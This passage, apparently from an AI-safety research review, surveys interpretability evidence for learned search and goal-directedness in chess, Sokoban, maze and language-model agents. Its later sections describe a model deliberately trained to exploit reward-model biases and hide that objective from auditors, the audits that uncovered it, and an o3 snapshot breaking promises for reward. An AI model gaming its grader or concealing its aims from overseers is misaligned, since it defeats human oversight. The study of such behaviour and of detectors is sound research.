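A few months later p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argued that Leela may only have learned patterns that span several moves. Such a pattern might require a knight that can reach g6, a pawn that has to capture it and a rook that can get to h4. A network that recognizes this pattern needs information about h4, so patching h4 would spoil its choice of move even if it doesn't search. The two explanations should lead to different results in unusual positions, because a procedure for calculating moves works on any legal position, while a pattern covers only what the network has seen in enough variations.

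Composed chess puzzles look unlike ordinary games, so p.b. collected 193,704 of them from a German association's website, removed those with invented rules or faulty solutions, and then narrowed the set to 1,895 in which only one move wins. Leela's network also outputs a forecast of the result. If it chose the right move because it had found a forced checkmate, it should also forecast a win.

The network picked the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its forecasts did not fit this account. Its forecast probability of winning stayed around 40% for the checkmate problems it solved, however many moves the checkmate took, and was about 30% for those it failed. The forecast fell to zero when White had far fewer pieces, even if the network had just chosen the winning move. The network also solved long checkmates more often than short ones, although long ones should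 be harder to calculate. p.b. suggested that composers of short problems must put all their ingenuity into the first move, which makes it harder to guess.

One of the Leela study's authors replied that these problems were probably so hard that the network often found the first move by luck, because the move looked natural. To avoid such cases, the study had discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve. The same author thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and p.b. allowed that look-ahead might occasionally contribute. p.b.'s results are good evidence that the network does not routinely calculate checkmates, but Jenner and colleagues had not claimed that it does.

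Neither study tested whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles with two lines of play, A and B, that were about equally good. The network gave the first move of each line a probability of about one half. Patching the square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa, so the network was using later moves from both lines. L12H12 also seemed to carry information along each line separately.

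This is the best evidence that Leela represents several candidates at once, but it is less clear that the network compares the two lines as plans. The network outputs probabilities that add up to one, so anything that makes B's first move less likely makes A's more likely. Two patterns that never interact, each supporting its own move, would produce the same result.

Cruz's other findings suggest both a general procedure and a collection of special cases. The probes found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though these were weak, and the third, fifth and seventh moves seemed to depend on similar mechanisms, which looks like one procedure applied repeatedly along a line. But the head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, and it mattered much more if the line ended in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, was more active when the line did not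 end in checkmate. In three-move puzzles where all the moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Solutions that the network discards

A search is supposed to determine what the system does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can play a different move even when its look-ahead works. They worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have played the winning move if stopped at an intermediate layer, but its final move was different. It solved 23,601 other puzzles that met the same criteria for difficulty.

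Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these "forgotten" puzzles and found much the same pattern. The third move's square was unusually important, L12H12 carried information from it, and probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles called for a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds the network made a quiet move instead. The later layers favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues call these preferences "safety priors", where "safety" means safe play in chess.

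To test whether the preferences caused the mistakes, they shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. That figure probably overstates how often the network recovered a solution it had already found, because in a general set of puzzles, the same shift also led it to solve 34% of those that no layer had solved before. Bold moves tend to solve puzzles, so a network that plays more boldly will do better whether or not it had already found the answer.

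In another check, which is more informative about search, they had the network evaluate the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen. It rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of forgotten puzzles. A one-move search using the network's own evaluations would therefore have avoided nearly all of these mistakes. So in a single pass, Leela does not reliably score the outcomes of its candidate moves and pick the best.

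Training did not reward the mistakes either. The network learned to imitate a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave 93% of its visits on average to the correct move. The network had probably learned from ordinary games that caution helps, and then applied this to rare positions where it doesn't. On these puzzles, Leela comes fairly close to the hypothetical idle searcher in the grid. A detector that found the look-ahead would correctly report what the network had computed, but someone who used the report to predict the network's move would be wrong.

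### A plan laid out on the Sokoban board

The Sokoban network is a DRC, the kind of agent Chung and colleagues counted as an implicit planner. It has only 1.29 million parameters and was trained on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes and four targets. At each step of the game, it runs the same three layers three times and keeps its activations for the next step. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step.

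Guez and colleagues, who introduced the DRC in 2019, found that it solves more levels if it sees the opening position several times before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues confirmed this with a copy they trained themselves in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%, though the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16. On levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, removing them made it push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes.

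The network also delays on its own. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this gives it time to plan. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions that were penalized less for standing still than for walking, and these replaced some of their circling with standing still.

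Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to watch the plan improve during this time. For each square, the probe predicts which way a box there will next move, if at all. Together, the predictions form a map of arrows from the boxes to the targets. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves correctly 50 steps in advance. With more thinking steps, the chains of arrows grew longer and matched the network's later moves more closely.

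To check whether the network uses this map, they edited its activations so that the probe would read a different direction on a box's square. The box then moved in the new direction about half the time. In many of the failures, the new direction would have pushed the box into an obvious dead end. When they counted an edit as successful if it could produce at least one alternative without a dead end, the figure rose to 82.5%. Editing the player's predicted path had much less effect, which suggests that the plan is mainly about the boxes. Once the editing stopped, the network usually made a better plan and followed it.

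So the network has a plan that controls its moves, but Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. Their definition of search was almost the same as explicit search, except that it allowed candidate plans to be partial. The network revised its plans, but they found no sign that it held two at once and no representation of each plan's value. Thinking also didn't help most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to consider the most possibilities. Garriga-Alonso, a co-author, had hoped to find the standard picture of search, but the probes had not confirmed it so far.

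### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

A year later, the same group revised its view of the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), this time inspecting all 96 of the network's channels by hand instead of using probes. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. Some of these channels represent moves that are coming soon and others represent later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square at different times and in different directions. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

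The researchers could then trace how the network's weights build a plan. The plan begins as short stretches of path next to the boxes and the targets. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend each stretch one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that extend a path straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it, so paths tend to turn only when something is in the way. Probe results in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* had already suggested that the network searches in both directions.

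When a path runs into an obstacle, negative numbers appear at the blocked end. The kernels that extended the path then pass these numbers back along it and erase it, which leaves room for another path. If two paths leave a box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both were active at first, but within two steps one had shut off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both paths stayed active.

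They tested this account by using it to change the network's behavior. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they made the extending kernels 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40-by-40 level. They also made it take the longer of two paths. Four other networks they trained independently had the same kinds of kernels and the same competition between channels.

On this evidence, Taufeeque and colleagues now describe the network as a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. Calling it a planner seems right, but the "value" is the strength of the activations along a path, which does not reflect the path's length even though each step lowers the score. The network tends to choose short paths because all paths grow at about the same speed and the shortest usually connects first. It does not need to compute how good each plan is to choose between them.

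This also explains why the 2024 value probe failed. The researchers looked for a number attached to each plan, but the network selects a plan through competition at each square. Their failure to find two plans at once is also understandable, since the losing path disappears within a couple of steps. They also excluded the first five steps of each episode from the probes' data because the plan was still forming.

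### Which marks of search turned up

Each network shows only some of the four marks that a search detector might look for:

| Mark of planted search | Leela's network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidates at once | Two lines of play in some positions | Two paths for one box, briefly |
| A score for each candidate that decides the choice | A score for each first move, but none known for a whole line | Activations that compete square by square, but no score for a whole plan |
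| Repeated computation that improves the plan | No repeated layers, though similar mechanisms serve the third, fifth and seventh moves | Yes |
| A separable objective | None identified | None identified |

A detector that required all four marks would find no search in either network. One that required only a plan that controls behaviour and improves with repeated computation would find search in the Sokoban network but not in Leela, which runs each of its 15 layers once. Information about future states is the only sign that both networks clearly show, but networks that predict the Game of Life show it too, even though they have no actions to choose between.

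Researchers have not identified a part of either network as its objective. Some of the Sokoban network's channels mark where the targets are, but that is no better evidence of an objective than the maze-solving networks' representation of the cheese's position was. Sandmann and colleagues changed how boldly Leela plays, which is a change in style more than in objective. A detector that looks for a separable objective would therefore fail on the two trained networks with the best evidence of planning.

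These researchers also used information that would not be available for an unfamiliar network. Jenner and colleagues knew which squares to patch because every puzzle came with its solution, and the Sokoban team could recognize a path because they knew where the boxes were going. Nobody can supply the correct plan in advance for a network whose goal is unknown.

### Fragments of search

Participants in an alignment training programme's winter 2022 cohort had predicted roughly this kind of mixture. They compared a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search a tree of possibilities and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. They expected networks to use a complicated stack of heuristics that borrows parts from several optimization methods, without a distinct search module. Their main argument was that a neat search procedure repeats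 one operation many times, while most networks pass each input once through a fixed series of different layers.

They drew two conclusions that matter for detectors. The first is that fragments of search would accumulate gradually, with no point at which a network begins to optimize, so there would be no clear warning sign to look for. The second is that findings from toy networks would be hard to transfer to larger ones, whose methods would be messier and more varied.

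Leela fits the prediction well. It has heads that serve particular kinds of tactic, and it looks several moves ahead in some positions, but a preference for safe play can override what the look-ahead finds. It treats the third, fifth and seventh moves similarly, slightly more so than the participants expected.

The Sokoban network fits less well, since a few kinds of kernel, applied repeatedly, do most of the planning. But this network is recurrent, and the participants had said that their arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. Architecture may matter a great deal. A network that can easily repeat a step may learn a compact search, while one that can't may learn many partial substitutes. Two networks that play different games are not enough to establish this.

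It is harder to judge whether search develops gradually during training, because most of these studies looked only at finished networks. In the dispute over Leela, p.b. argued that there must be a turning point in training at which a network starts to replace stored knowledge with a general algorithm, and thought Leela had not reached it. The study's author agreed most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but did not see why there should be a turning point between a lookup table and brute-force search.

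In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how the benefit of extra thinking time changed over training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of play. It then grew a little more and levelled off on hard levels, but slowly declined on medium levels. They speculate that the network had learned better heuristics for when to stop and think. If so, a detector that relied on the benefit of extra thinking time would have given lower readings on medium levels as training went on, even though the network was still planning.

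### The bag-of-heuristics thesis

A bolder view is that these networks contain only heuristics. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learns from its training data, such as a lookup or a logical "and". Each layer contains many of these functions, and later layers use their outputs. On this view, a network handles new situations by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The post also suggests, less confidently, that learning and combining enough heuristics could produce general intelligence.

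This definition covers any small step in a computation, not only rules that map a situation to an action tendency. The thesis therefore doesn't rule out search, and the author accepts that a network may use heuristics to search or plan. The author was not sure whether Leela had learned general look-ahead or only patterns that span several moves, but thought the thesis was consistent with either.

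The author admits that this flexibility is also the thesis's main weakness, because any computation counts as a bag of heuristics if the bag is large enough. The testable claim is that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics. The author guesses that a thousand to a million of them might account for a network's response to one input. Researchers can also find simple heuristics more easily than anything more elaborate, so the evidence so far probably makes the thesis look better than it should.

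The Sokoban network supports the testable claim to some extent, since Taufeeque and colleagues could explain most of its channels in a few words each, though they could not explain 21 of the 96. But the example also shows that the thesis is little help in deciding whether a network searches. A kernel that extends a path by one square is a heuristic in the post's sense, and it compares nothing. When many such kernels run repeatedly on the same board, and the channels suppress one another, the network as a whole compares alternative paths and selects one. A detector that examined these parts separately could find only heuristics.

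The post also quotes a more specific prediction that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had made about four years earlier. He thought that systems trained by reinforcement learning looked like a grab bag of heuristics, which would become more general as the systems grew more powerful. But he expected that the systems still would not divide naturally into an objective function, a model of the world and a search. The Sokoban network is small and plays one game, but so far it fits his prediction. Its kernels encode where each move leads, so they are a model of the world. They also carry out the search by extending and erasing paths, and the speed at which they work produces the preference for short paths. Removing the kernels to get rid of the search would therefore also remove the model and much of the preference.

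## What do context-dependent drives look like inside trained agents?

Shard theory holds that training produces several drives that different situations activate. An agent that seems to pursue more than one thing is a better test of the theory than a network that plays only chess or Sokoban. Alex Turner, one of the theory's two originators, and his colleagues found such an agent among those that Langosco and colleagues had trained.

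### Cheese or corner

The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Its network has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. It has no memory and sees the entire maze before every move. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top right, and occasionally ends up in neither place.

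Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a pattern in these choices. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting cheese would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the top right corner, a long walk from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line.

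The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. The team's first account of the work, a 2023 post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes a mouse that detours four squares for cheese near the corner but, in another maze, won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from it.

The straight-line distance is the most interesting of the three for shard theory. A mouse can't walk through walls, so an efficient planner would consider only the length of the walk. If cheese that looks close attracts the mouse more, seeing it nearby may activate the drive. Turner proposed testing for this effect before the project began, because shard theory predicted it. But the evidence for it is weak. The two distances from the fork have a correlation of 0.886, and leaving out the straight-line one lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and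 colleagues ran the same analysis on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes. Straight-line distance had no effect in three and a slight effect opposite to the predicted direction in a fourth.

The two pulls don't fully describe the mouse's behaviour either. In one maze it settles towards the bottom right, well short of the corner. The team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but later concluded that the mouse's goals are richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right".

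### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was. To test what these channels do, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another. This changed the mouse's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect the mouse mainly through the cheese's position, though they carry some other information too.

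The team then edited the channels by hand. Setting just one of 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a high value often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit worked best for places near the route to the top right corner. One team member guessed, without collecting statistics, that editing all 11 channels would send the mouse to the top left of a large maze about half the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time.

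Mini and colleagues measured this control by calculating the probability that the mouse would take each step of the direct route to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 per step when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step route exactly about 3% of the time, although a mouse that strays can still find its way back. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

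In another experiment, the team recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner strengthened the mouse's tendency to go there, while subtracting it had no effect.

Subtracting the cheese vector often makes the mouse behave exactly as if the cheese were not there, so the edit may hide the cheese and leave any drive towards it intact. A reader of the original post raised the same doubt about channel 55, asking why it should count as part of the mouse's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. The team replied that "motivation" is only a name for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place that tracks the cheese, and that channel 55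 belongs to that part. Another reply was that different cheese channels seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions, which would fit shard theory well. The evidence for this is preliminary. For example, editing channel 42 affects a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55.

Near the network's output, the channels relate more to moves than to places. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) describes channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, which is high when the route to the cheese begins with a step up. Its readings were very different for two mazes that differed by a single wall, so the network has taken the walls into account by this stage. When the cheese was in its usual region, a high reading almost always meant that the route to it did begin with a step up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the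 mazes with a high reading, but that was usually not the way to the cheese. Changing the channel's values raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found cheese in the bottom right corner from 40% to 52%. The post suggests that many such channels each push for a direction and that the last layers add up the pushes.

### How far the cheese's influence reaches

A later experimenter studied the same network in a maze with no walls. Without cheese, the mouse preferred the top right only near an edge or corner, and had no clear direction in the middle. Adding cheese sharply changed its moves on nearby squares but hardly affected them farther away.

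Probes on almost every layer could detect whether there was cheese in the maze, wherever the mouse was, although the experimenter had expected the network's information about the cheese to be local too. But the cheese's effect on the activations grew as the mouse approached, and was largest in the later layers.

This is roughly what a context-dependent drive should look like, since the information is always present but influences the mouse only at close range. A probe that finds the cheese in the network's activations therefore doesn't show whether the mouse is pursuing it at that moment. The probe results are unsurprising, because the cheese is visible in the network's input image. Open mazes are also very different from the ones the mouse trained in.

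### Could a single objective explain the mouse?

A planner with a single objective could produce many of these results. It would also need to represent the cheese's location, and editing that representation would send it toward the wrong place. The edits to channel 55 therefore don't show that the mouse has several drives. The summed pushes toward each move don't show it either, because most networks of this kind end by adding up support for each move, and the earlier layers could already have compared routes.

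Even the choice between cheese and corner could come from one objective. Suppose a planner values the cheese at 10 points and the corner at 8, and each step needed to reach them reduces the value by 1%. Cheese 20 steps away is worth 8.2 points and a corner 10 steps away is worth 7.2, so the planner goes to the cheese. If the cheese is 40 steps away instead, it is worth only 6.7, so the planner goes to the corner. An observer would infer different goals in different mazes, although the objective is the same.

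This planner would ignore straight-line distance because its objective counts only steps. If that effect is real, it rules out the simplest kind of planner, but not some less efficient ones. The search algorithm A\* often uses straight-line distance to decide which routes to try first, so an A\* planner that stopped early might miss cheese that was far away in a straight line. A planner that looked only a few steps ahead would also respond to cheese only at close range. We could also say that the mouse values cheese more near the corner, but an objective adjusted after the fact like this could fit even a bottle cap's behavior.

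One member of the team thinks search is basically ruled out, because a convolutional network can hardly represent it. The experiments can't settle whether the network searches, because nobody looked inside it for candidate routes. They do count against an efficient planner that seeks only the cheese, since it would have gone to the cheese every time. A critic suspected that the mixed behaviour came from a weak training method, and offered an even bet that an agent trained with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its world, would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes.

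### A language model in a grid

A prompt gives a language model its goal, but the model may also have picked up other drives from the text it was trained on. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The model receives a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. It must reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it writes out reasoning before each step.

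The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15, ranging from grids with no inner walls to dense mazes. All the model's moves were optimal in the open grids, but only 66.6% were in the densest. They then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affected the model's performance by a statistically significant amount. The mouse would probably fail such a test, since rotating a maze can move the cheese away from the top right. But passing it doesn't require planning, because a rule like "step towards the goal unless there is a wall in the way" works equally well in any orientation.

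Next, the researchers put a locked door in front of the goal and a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

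This looks like the behaviour of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which collected surplus keys, but the tendency was weaker. Only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal when the door was missing, so roughly 2% of all its moves were mistakes towards the key. Some of these could have been accidental, since many wrong moves lead towards any given square by chance.

The researchers suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and didn't fully suppress this association when the prompt gave it another goal. That would be a context-activated drive, much as shard theory describes. But the prompt may have caused the behavior instead. It explained how keys and doors work, and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. A planner with one objective might go for the key because it had misread these instructions.

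### A blurred map

To find out what the model represented internally, the researchers recorded its activations just before it began to reason and trained probes to reconstruct the grid from them. Each probe took the activations and the coordinates of one square and predicted what was on that square. A small neural network probe was right about 70 to 75% of the time, depending on grid size, while a linear probe was right only 39% of the time.

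The researchers take this gap as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the design of the linear probe may explain much of the gap. A linear probe adds up its inputs with fixed weights, so it can't use one part of the activations for one square and a different part for another. Researchers avoided this problem in the Othello experiments by training separate probes for the squares, and a similar set of linear probes might do better here.

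The better probe recovered an imprecise map. It found the goal's true square at least 83% of the time at every grid size, but usually labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best guess for the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids. It was worse at locating walls.

An agent with an inaccurate map may make wrong moves while still pursuing its goal. So the researchers worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the moves the agent made. Averaged over grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the mistakes came from inaccurate maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

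The 58% is promising, but in an open grid, a map with the goal in a random place would make about half of all moves look right, because two of the four possible moves usually bring an agent closer to the goal. In grids with few walls, the decoded map did much better than that, accounting for 88% of wrong moves. In the densest grids, where the model made the most mistakes, it accounted for only 37%. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (87% against 82.5% on average), which suggests that some of the blur in the decoded map came from the probe.

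Plans were harder to recover than the map. The researchers trained decoders to predict the model's next ten moves together from its activations. Before the model reasoned, the best decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but that is a very low bar, because a path often continues in the same direction. The Sokoban network's plans were readable dozens of steps ahead. But GPT-OSS-20B reasoned afresh before every move, so it may never have formed a longer plan.

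Finally, the researchers tried to change the model's moves by editing its activations. With the mouse, editing a single number had often been enough to do this. They moved the goal or the model's position so that a different move became correct, then copied activations from the model's run on one version of the grid into its run on the other. In 456 attempts, each at one of three layers, the model's move never changed. Copying the activations at every layer did change it, but that is close to giving the model the other grid.

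### What a search detector would make of these agents

A detector that looks for a stored target and confirms it by checking that an edit redirects the agent might well flag the mouse's network, where channel 55 passes that check fairly often. The target it found would be the position of the cheese, which the mouse failed to reach in more than a quarter of the mazes with a fork. The same detector would find nothing at any of the three layers tested in GPT-OSS-20B, although that model reached the goal in every run with a locked door. The detector would therefore give a higher reading for the agent that pursued its supposed goal less dependably.

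Tests on planted networks could easily miss this problem if the networks' makers store the objective in one place. In GPT-OSS-20B, information about the goal is coarse and apparently spread over many layers. If a team lowered its detector's threshold to allow for this, the detector would also flag networks that merely represent a visible object, as the mouse's network does with distant cheese.

On the present evidence, a detector for candidate plans would do no better. The decoder for GPT-OSS-20B was trained to produce one sequence of moves, so it couldn't have shown whether the model represented more than one.

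### Planning in written reasoning

A language model can also search across several passes through its network without searching within any one of them. It writes one token at a time, and each pass can use everything that earlier passes wrote. Suppose a model writes that the route to the right takes 6 steps, that the route to the left takes 8, and that it will therefore go right. That is explicit search, but each pass added only one token. A detector that examined the pass that gave the final answer might find only a network copying a conclusion it had already written down.

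The grid-world study contains some evidence that GPT-OSS-20B made its decisions in its written reasoning. Once the model had finished reasoning, the probability of the action token was close to 1, so the researchers couldn't use it to measure the model's uncertainty. Their decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the reasoning, up from 41.5% before it, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the layout of the grid and towards the choice of the next move.

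They didn't test whether the text compared routes, but they read some of the reasoning from preliminary trials on grids where the model could see only nearby squares. It was almost entirely about the next step from the current position. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, reasoned in the same way and moved towards dead ends it already knew about, so a model that can plan in writing evidently won't always do so.

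How much a model writes also depends on its settings. The researchers kept GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort low because otherwise it would not finish on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. On a small grid, the same network might move almost at once with less effort but compare several routes first with more. A detector that examined only the network's weights would have to produce the same result in both cases.

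## What do language models with planted objectives add?

Researchers who plant an objective in a language model train it on documents or examples until it behaves as if it had that objective. They usually let training determine whether the model compares plans or follows rules, whereas the makers of a planted optimizer choose how it pursues its objective. Such models might therefore be a fairer standard for graded goal-directedness than the fifty planning networks. But they must actually pursue an outcome, and a detector that works on them must also work on objectives that nobody planted.

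### A model that exploits its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such model, built by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Developers often train chatbots to give responses that score highly with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for omelettes. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on documents that presented these biases as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, but not the other five.

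The model exploited biases that it had never been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model was pursuing a high score. At first the model readily admitted this. The researchers then trained it to hide the objective, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions, so hiding the objective also became a way to score highly.

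Four teams who didn't know what the trainers had done then investigated the model. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. The successful teams had found the few documents about reward-model biases, and could then read the full list there or ask the model what it knew about them.

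Through conversation alone, auditors found many quirks but learned little about their cause. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors started its answer with a hidden note about what not to mention, it sometimes continued that it should avoid mentioning reward models. The fastest team used sparse features of the model's activations. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of these led to the crucial documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher.

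This seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding, but the researchers found the documents equally well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. Sparse features did better in another test, in which the model wrote a recipe with unwanted chocolate. Features about reward-model biases were active alongside those about cooking, while a search for similar text found only more recipes. The researchers confirmed that these bias features helped cause the model to add chocolate by switching them on and off.

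This audit was a fairly easy test of goal detection because the training data contained documents that described the objective. Anthropic acknowledges that auditors of a real model can't count on finding such documents. If a model came to pursue high scores through ordinary training, its training data might not contain any.

### One objective or many habits?

If the model had learned 47 separate habits, it should not have shown the five biases it never practised. But a high score need not have been its goal. It might have learned a general rule to do what the documents describe whenever one of their biases applies. That rule covers the five extra biases, because the documents describe those too, but not a bias that the documents never mention.

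Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They compared two ways of training the model after it had read the documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce good examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Both made the model exploit the biases it practised. DPO also made it exploit the held-out biases more often than it had after reading the documents alone, while SFT made it exploit them less often.

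The same documents therefore led to something like a general objective under DPO and something like a set of habits under SFT. Imperfect filtering may explain the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove every example in which a held-out bias applied, but their filter may have missed some in which the model ignored the bias. SFT would then have taught the model to ignore it. DPO learns only from the difference between the two responses in a pair, and usually neither exploited the held-out bias, so it would not have taught the model to ignore it.

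A further test can distinguish a model that wants high scores from one that follows the general rule of copying any preference it reads about. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, for instance for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. In some versions the preference belonged to reward models, and in others to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model that wants high scores should use bullet points more often in the first case, whereas a model that follows the general rule should use them equally often in both. In the original Haiku model, the difference between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

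Llama's behaviour thus fits the general rule better than it fits the pursuit of high scores, though Llama may just have been worse at identifying the article as relevant. The evidence for Haiku is stronger, but 11 points is not a large effect for a model that supposedly does whatever reward models rate highly.

In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues also found a sparse feature that was active when Llama quoted a country's population, added pointless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the documents about the biases. This suggests that the behaviours share a mechanism rather than being separate habits, but the general rule would explain a shared feature as well as an objective would. The feature is also hard to interpret, because in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry.

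Even if Haiku does pursue high scores, it does not have to search for ways to get them. It could recall which features reward models score highly in the kind of text it is writing, and add those. If a search detector found nothing in Haiku, the researchers could not tell whether the detector was right, because they know which objective they planted but not how the model pursues it. Haiku is therefore better for testing detectors of goal pursuit than detectors of search.

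### Changing what a model believes

The news-article test gives a model a new belief about what earns reward and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking in the same way, but they add the belief through fine-tuning, because a model might recognize a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

The first attempts failed because they changed the model's beliefs about only one party at a time. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The final method therefore gives the model beliefs about two parties whose preferences conflict. One copy of the model learns from documents that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy learns the reverse.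 If the code follows the grader in both copies, the model can't be inferring what users want from the grader's preference.

Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks at a rate R₁ and the second at a rate R₂. The score is the difference in log odds:

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

Højmark and colleagues use log odds because a rate close to 0 or 100% can't move much further. In the promise-breaking task, the early o3 snapshot's rates of 40% and 24% give a gap of about 0.7, while the late snapshot's 87% and 9% give about 4.2. The late snapshot broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Almost the whole gap came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

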